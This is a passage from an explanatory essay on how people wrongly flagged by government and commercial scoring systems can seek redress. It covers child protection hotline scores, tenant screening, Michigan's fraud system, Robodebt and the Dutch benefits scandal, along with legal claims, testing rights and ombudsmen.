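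From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the system had decided without human involvement and found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. Some people had already lost wages or tax refunds. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that they could seek money for violations of the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year.

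The mother in the motel would struggle to use these cases. She has a strong constitutional right to raise her son, but an investigation leaves him with her, so a court may decide the county hasn't taken anything from her yet. If the county removes him, she gets a hearing, but it concerns his safety rather than the score that started the investigation. Tom's claim is weaker because he is asking for an apartment he has never had, and a place on a waiting list rarely counts as property. He would have a better case if the county used a score to end a rent subsidy he was already receiving.

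### Discrimination claims

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a federal housing voucher, applied for an apartment in 2021. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a score of 324, and the landlord required 443. She had a good reference from her previous landlord, but the management company told her it did not accept appeals.

She and other renters argued in *Louis v. SafeRent* that the score relied too much on credit history and didn't account for vouchers, which pay much of the rent. They said this disproportionately hurt Black and Hispanic voucher holders. This is a disparate impact claim, which doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million, including lawyers' fees, without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless outside experts approved the score.

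The federal government is retreating from disparate impact law. President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give disparate impact cases low priority. The Justice Department repealed its rule on the disparate impact of federally funded programs that December, and HUD proposed in January 2026 to drop its housing rule. Renters can still bring disparate impact cases themselves, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them.

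Families in child protection cases have fewer legal options when they allege racial discrimination. The main law against racial discrimination in federally funded programs lets individuals sue over intentional discrimination but leaves disparate impact to federal agencies. A mother who could prove that a score flagged Black families too often would probably still need evidence that the county meant to treat them worse.

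The Americans with Disabilities Act gives disabled parents a better way to challenge a score. Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, told the ABA Journal that the law forbids public agencies from using screening criteria that single out people with disabilities. Putnam-Hornstein replied that she knew of no risk assessment in the field, on paper or on a computer, that leaves out parents' mental health and substance use. These factors can be relevant to a child's safety, but a diagnosis alone doesn't show neglect. A court would therefore have to decide whether the tool measures danger or mostly penalizes disability.

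### Suing a contractor or vendor

Constitutional rights apply mainly against the government, but a private organization must also respect them when it exercises power that the government has given it. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a doctor whom a state had hired to treat prisoners. A charity that removes children under a county's authority is in a similar position. Public funding alone isn't enough for the rule to apply. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Court found that a private school paid almost entirely by public bodies was not acting as the government when it fired staff. A charity that only receives a grant to run a shelter is more like that school.

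Other laws cover private companies directly. The renters could sue SafeRent because fair housing law applies to both public and private defendants. People may also be able to sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care and that its mistake caused the harm.

The government can usually sue a vendor for breaking its contract, but the people affected usually can't. In 2017 an Indiana court ordered IBM to pay the state $78 million, after deducting fees the state owed the company, over a failed project to automate welfare applications. The award did not compensate the families who had wrongly lost benefits.

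### When a score only informs a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Where an exception allows such a decision, people must still have safeguards, usually including human review and a chance to contest the result. An agency can argue that these protections don't apply when a social worker makes the final decision.

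The EU's top court narrowed that loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if another organization "draws strongly" on it. Under that test, Allegheny's default rule for high scores might qualify, but a score shown without a recommendation probably wouldn't. In 2025 the court ruled that a person affected by an automated decision can demand a clear explanation of how the organization used their data. A company that claims a trade secret may have to show the details to a regulator or judge, who decides what to disclose.

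Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further because it covers decisions that people make with a system's help. Someone seriously affected by a high-risk system can ask the operator to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, and this year's postponement covered a different chapter. But that chapter determines which systems count as high-risk, so people probably can't rely on the right until December 2, 2027. Even then, Article 86 won't entitle them to a reversal, and a child protection score may not count as high-risk.

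US courts have also given weight to the fact that a human made the decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a commercial risk score with a secret method when sentencing a man, partly because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. A county could likewise argue that its staff had reasons for a decision other than a hotline score, and a parent could seldom refute that from an ordinary case file.

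### Two benefit scandals

Australia and the Netherlands have paid large-scale redress for unlawful debts after years of pressure. Both scandals involved benefit systems, not child protection or housing lists, and the people affected knew something had happened because the government demanded money from them.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic rather than a predictive model. The government took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 two-week periods for which people report earnings for benefits. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits. Averaging gave her an income of A$500 in every period, so she appeared to have hidden earnings while on benefits. The government then expected her to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

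People who received debt notices began sharing their stories online soon after the scheme expanded in 2016. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish his decisions, and the government continued the scheme. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a case that Deanna Amato brought with help from Victoria Legal Aid.

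By then the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A class action settlement in 2020 confirmed refunds of about A$751 million, canceled the remaining debts and added A$112 million in compensation, only a few hundred dollars per person. Two mothers later told a royal commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. The commission also uncovered evidence that officials had known of the legal problems, and the class action lawyers used that evidence to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

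The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that many repay all of their childcare benefits, often because of small mistakes. It also used a model to choose claims for extra checks, and for years the model counted lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. But harsh repayment rules and officials' suspicions caused much of the harm, so a more accurate model wouldn't have prevented the scandal.

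In 2014, the lawyer Eva González Pérez began fighting the authority on behalf of a group of parents. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, helped uncover the wider pattern. The government resigned in January 2021. The state pays at least €30,000 to each parent it recognizes as a victim. By 2025 it had recognized more than 40,000 parents, so the minimum payments alone come to over €1.2 billion. Some parents waited years for a full assessment of their losses.

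Statistics Netherlands counted 1,675 children of affected parents whom authorities had placed outside their homes between 2015 and 2021. It later compared these families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely. The comparison describes averages, so debt may still have contributed to some of the removals. A payment of €30,000 can clear a family's remaining debts but can't make up for the years a child spent away from home.

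A New York family that gets extra scrutiny because of a score receives nothing comparable to the bill that comes with a false debt. Hundreds of families could therefore have the same complaint without knowing that others shared it.

### Letting people test the score

Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that an explanation is of little use to someone who can't check it. The study covers 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Among cases that had ended, people who got at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those who got none won 1 of 11. In four cases the organization gave a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four challengers lost.

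As Stewart acknowledges, these figures don't show that access causes people to win. Lawyers tend to take strong cases, judges may be more willing to order disclosure in them, and people with no evidence may never sue. One researcher did all the coding, and another table in the study lists 13 failed or successful cases without evidence instead of 11. Stewart also describes SafeRent as a dispute about eviction records, although the renters' main complaint was about credit history and vouchers. The counts are more useful as a rough guide to where challenges fail than as precise success rates.

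The proposed solution would let people rerun their own case with changed facts. Someone who received an adverse decision could ask within 30 days and test up to 50 variations on the version of the model that scored them. They would see the new scores but not the formula. They could appeal if a change that shouldn't matter reversed the outcome, moved them more than 15 percentile points, or moved them more than 5 points when they were close to the threshold. They could also appeal if at least three tests suggested a known kind of discrimination.

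A lawyer for the mother in the motel could ask the county to rerun the model without the ex-partner's two calls. If her score fell from 18 to 15, the default investigation would no longer apply, and the county would have to justify counting the calls. It might succeed, because past reports do help predict removals, but the mother would at least know how much the calls had affected her score. Tom could do the same with his emergency room visits, although he would also need to know how the new score changed his rank.

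Stewart would apply these rights to advisory scores too. The agency should explain why a small change in the facts affects the score so much if the score influenced a worker, or why it uses the tool if the score had no influence. An agency could reasonably answer the second point by saying that a score can improve decisions on average without affecting every case. It should still be able to say what effect the score had in the case at hand.

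The proposal fits housing better than child protection. Stewart lists housing among the areas where people should get full testing rights but doesn't list child protection, and an investigation may not count as an adverse decision. People also can't use the right unless they know about the tool, so a county would have to notify every family it scored, or at least every family it investigated partly because of a score.

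Many people would need help deciding what to test. Stewart suggests standard tests that run on request, reports in plain language, and publicly funded advisers in places such as libraries. Most people probably wouldn't use the right to test. Americans file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, roughly 4 for every 100 people with active credit. The rate could be even lower among parents who fear the agency.

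### Ombudsmen, lawyers and group claims

An ombudsman can investigate a complaint without the parent having to sue, and could examine a score in confidence. But the two benefit scandals show that an ombudsman also needs adequate powers and access to information. The Dutch national ombudsman criticized the tax authority in 2017 and recommended compensation for a group of families, but the authority didn't act promptly. Australia's ombudsman examined Robodebt the same year and recommended better letters and procedures, but did not find that the scheme was unlawful. The royal commission later concluded that government departments had misled the ombudsman. An ombudsman for scoring tools would need the power to take records directly from the agency's systems, and ideally the power to suspend a decision while checking it.

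Funded lawyers have a better record. Publicly funded legal services helped expose the problems in Arkansas and Australia, and the ACLU did so in Idaho. Good lawyers can also help in ordinary cases. Gerber, Pang and colleagues (2019) studied New York parents whose lawyers worked in teams with social workers and parent advocates. Over four years, these parents' children spent an average of 118 fewer days in foster care than children whose parents had lawyers working alone, with no sign that they were less safe. Such lawyers could deal with hotline scores only if they were available during the investigation, instead of after the agency goes to court.

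Group claims make sense when one error affects thousands of people whose individual losses are too small to justify hiring an expert. They also mean a frightened parent doesn't have to complain alone. US legal aid offices that receive money from the federal Legal Services Corporation can't bring class actions, but states could fund separate offices to bring them or let an attorney general act for everyone affected. Group claims work best when the mistake is the same for everyone, as with income averaging. They would be harder to bring against a hotline score if workers had sometimes ignored it.

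### Could disclosure help abusers or sway judges?

Giving a parent the data behind a score could endanger someone else. An abusive father might learn that his partner had sought counseling or visited a shelter, or work out who had called the hotline. An agency can reduce the danger by showing each adult only their own information and hiding anything that could identify a reporter. If that leaves too little information to check the score, the agency could give the full record to the parent's lawyer under a court order not to share it. This takes staff time, but agencies already have to remove confidential details from case files.

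A dangerous parent might also try to lower a future score by avoiding doctors or moving to another county. That risk is a reason to keep the exact weights confidential, and perhaps to delay disclosure until the investigation ends, but not to hide that the tool exists. Allegheny County describes its tool on its website.

Allegheny officials have resisted giving judges a family's score because they did not want it to influence the case. The digital rights group EFF replies that a score the county considers unfit for a judge shouldn't be used to target families either. That doesn't quite follow, because a rough estimate can be good enough for deciding which calls to investigate but far too weak to justify removing a child. About 45 percent of Allegheny referrals with the top score of 20 did not lead to a placement within two years, and a judge who saw only the score might easily overestimate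 the risk.

A court could give the score to both sides' lawyers and bar them from using it as evidence that the parent is dangerous. The parent's lawyer could still use it to find a false record or show that the investigation began with a mistake. If the judge needed to see the score for that purpose, the county could attach the score's error rates and a warning. Wisconsin's Supreme Court required written warnings of this kind in *Loomis*, but a warning can't ensure that a judge ignores the score.
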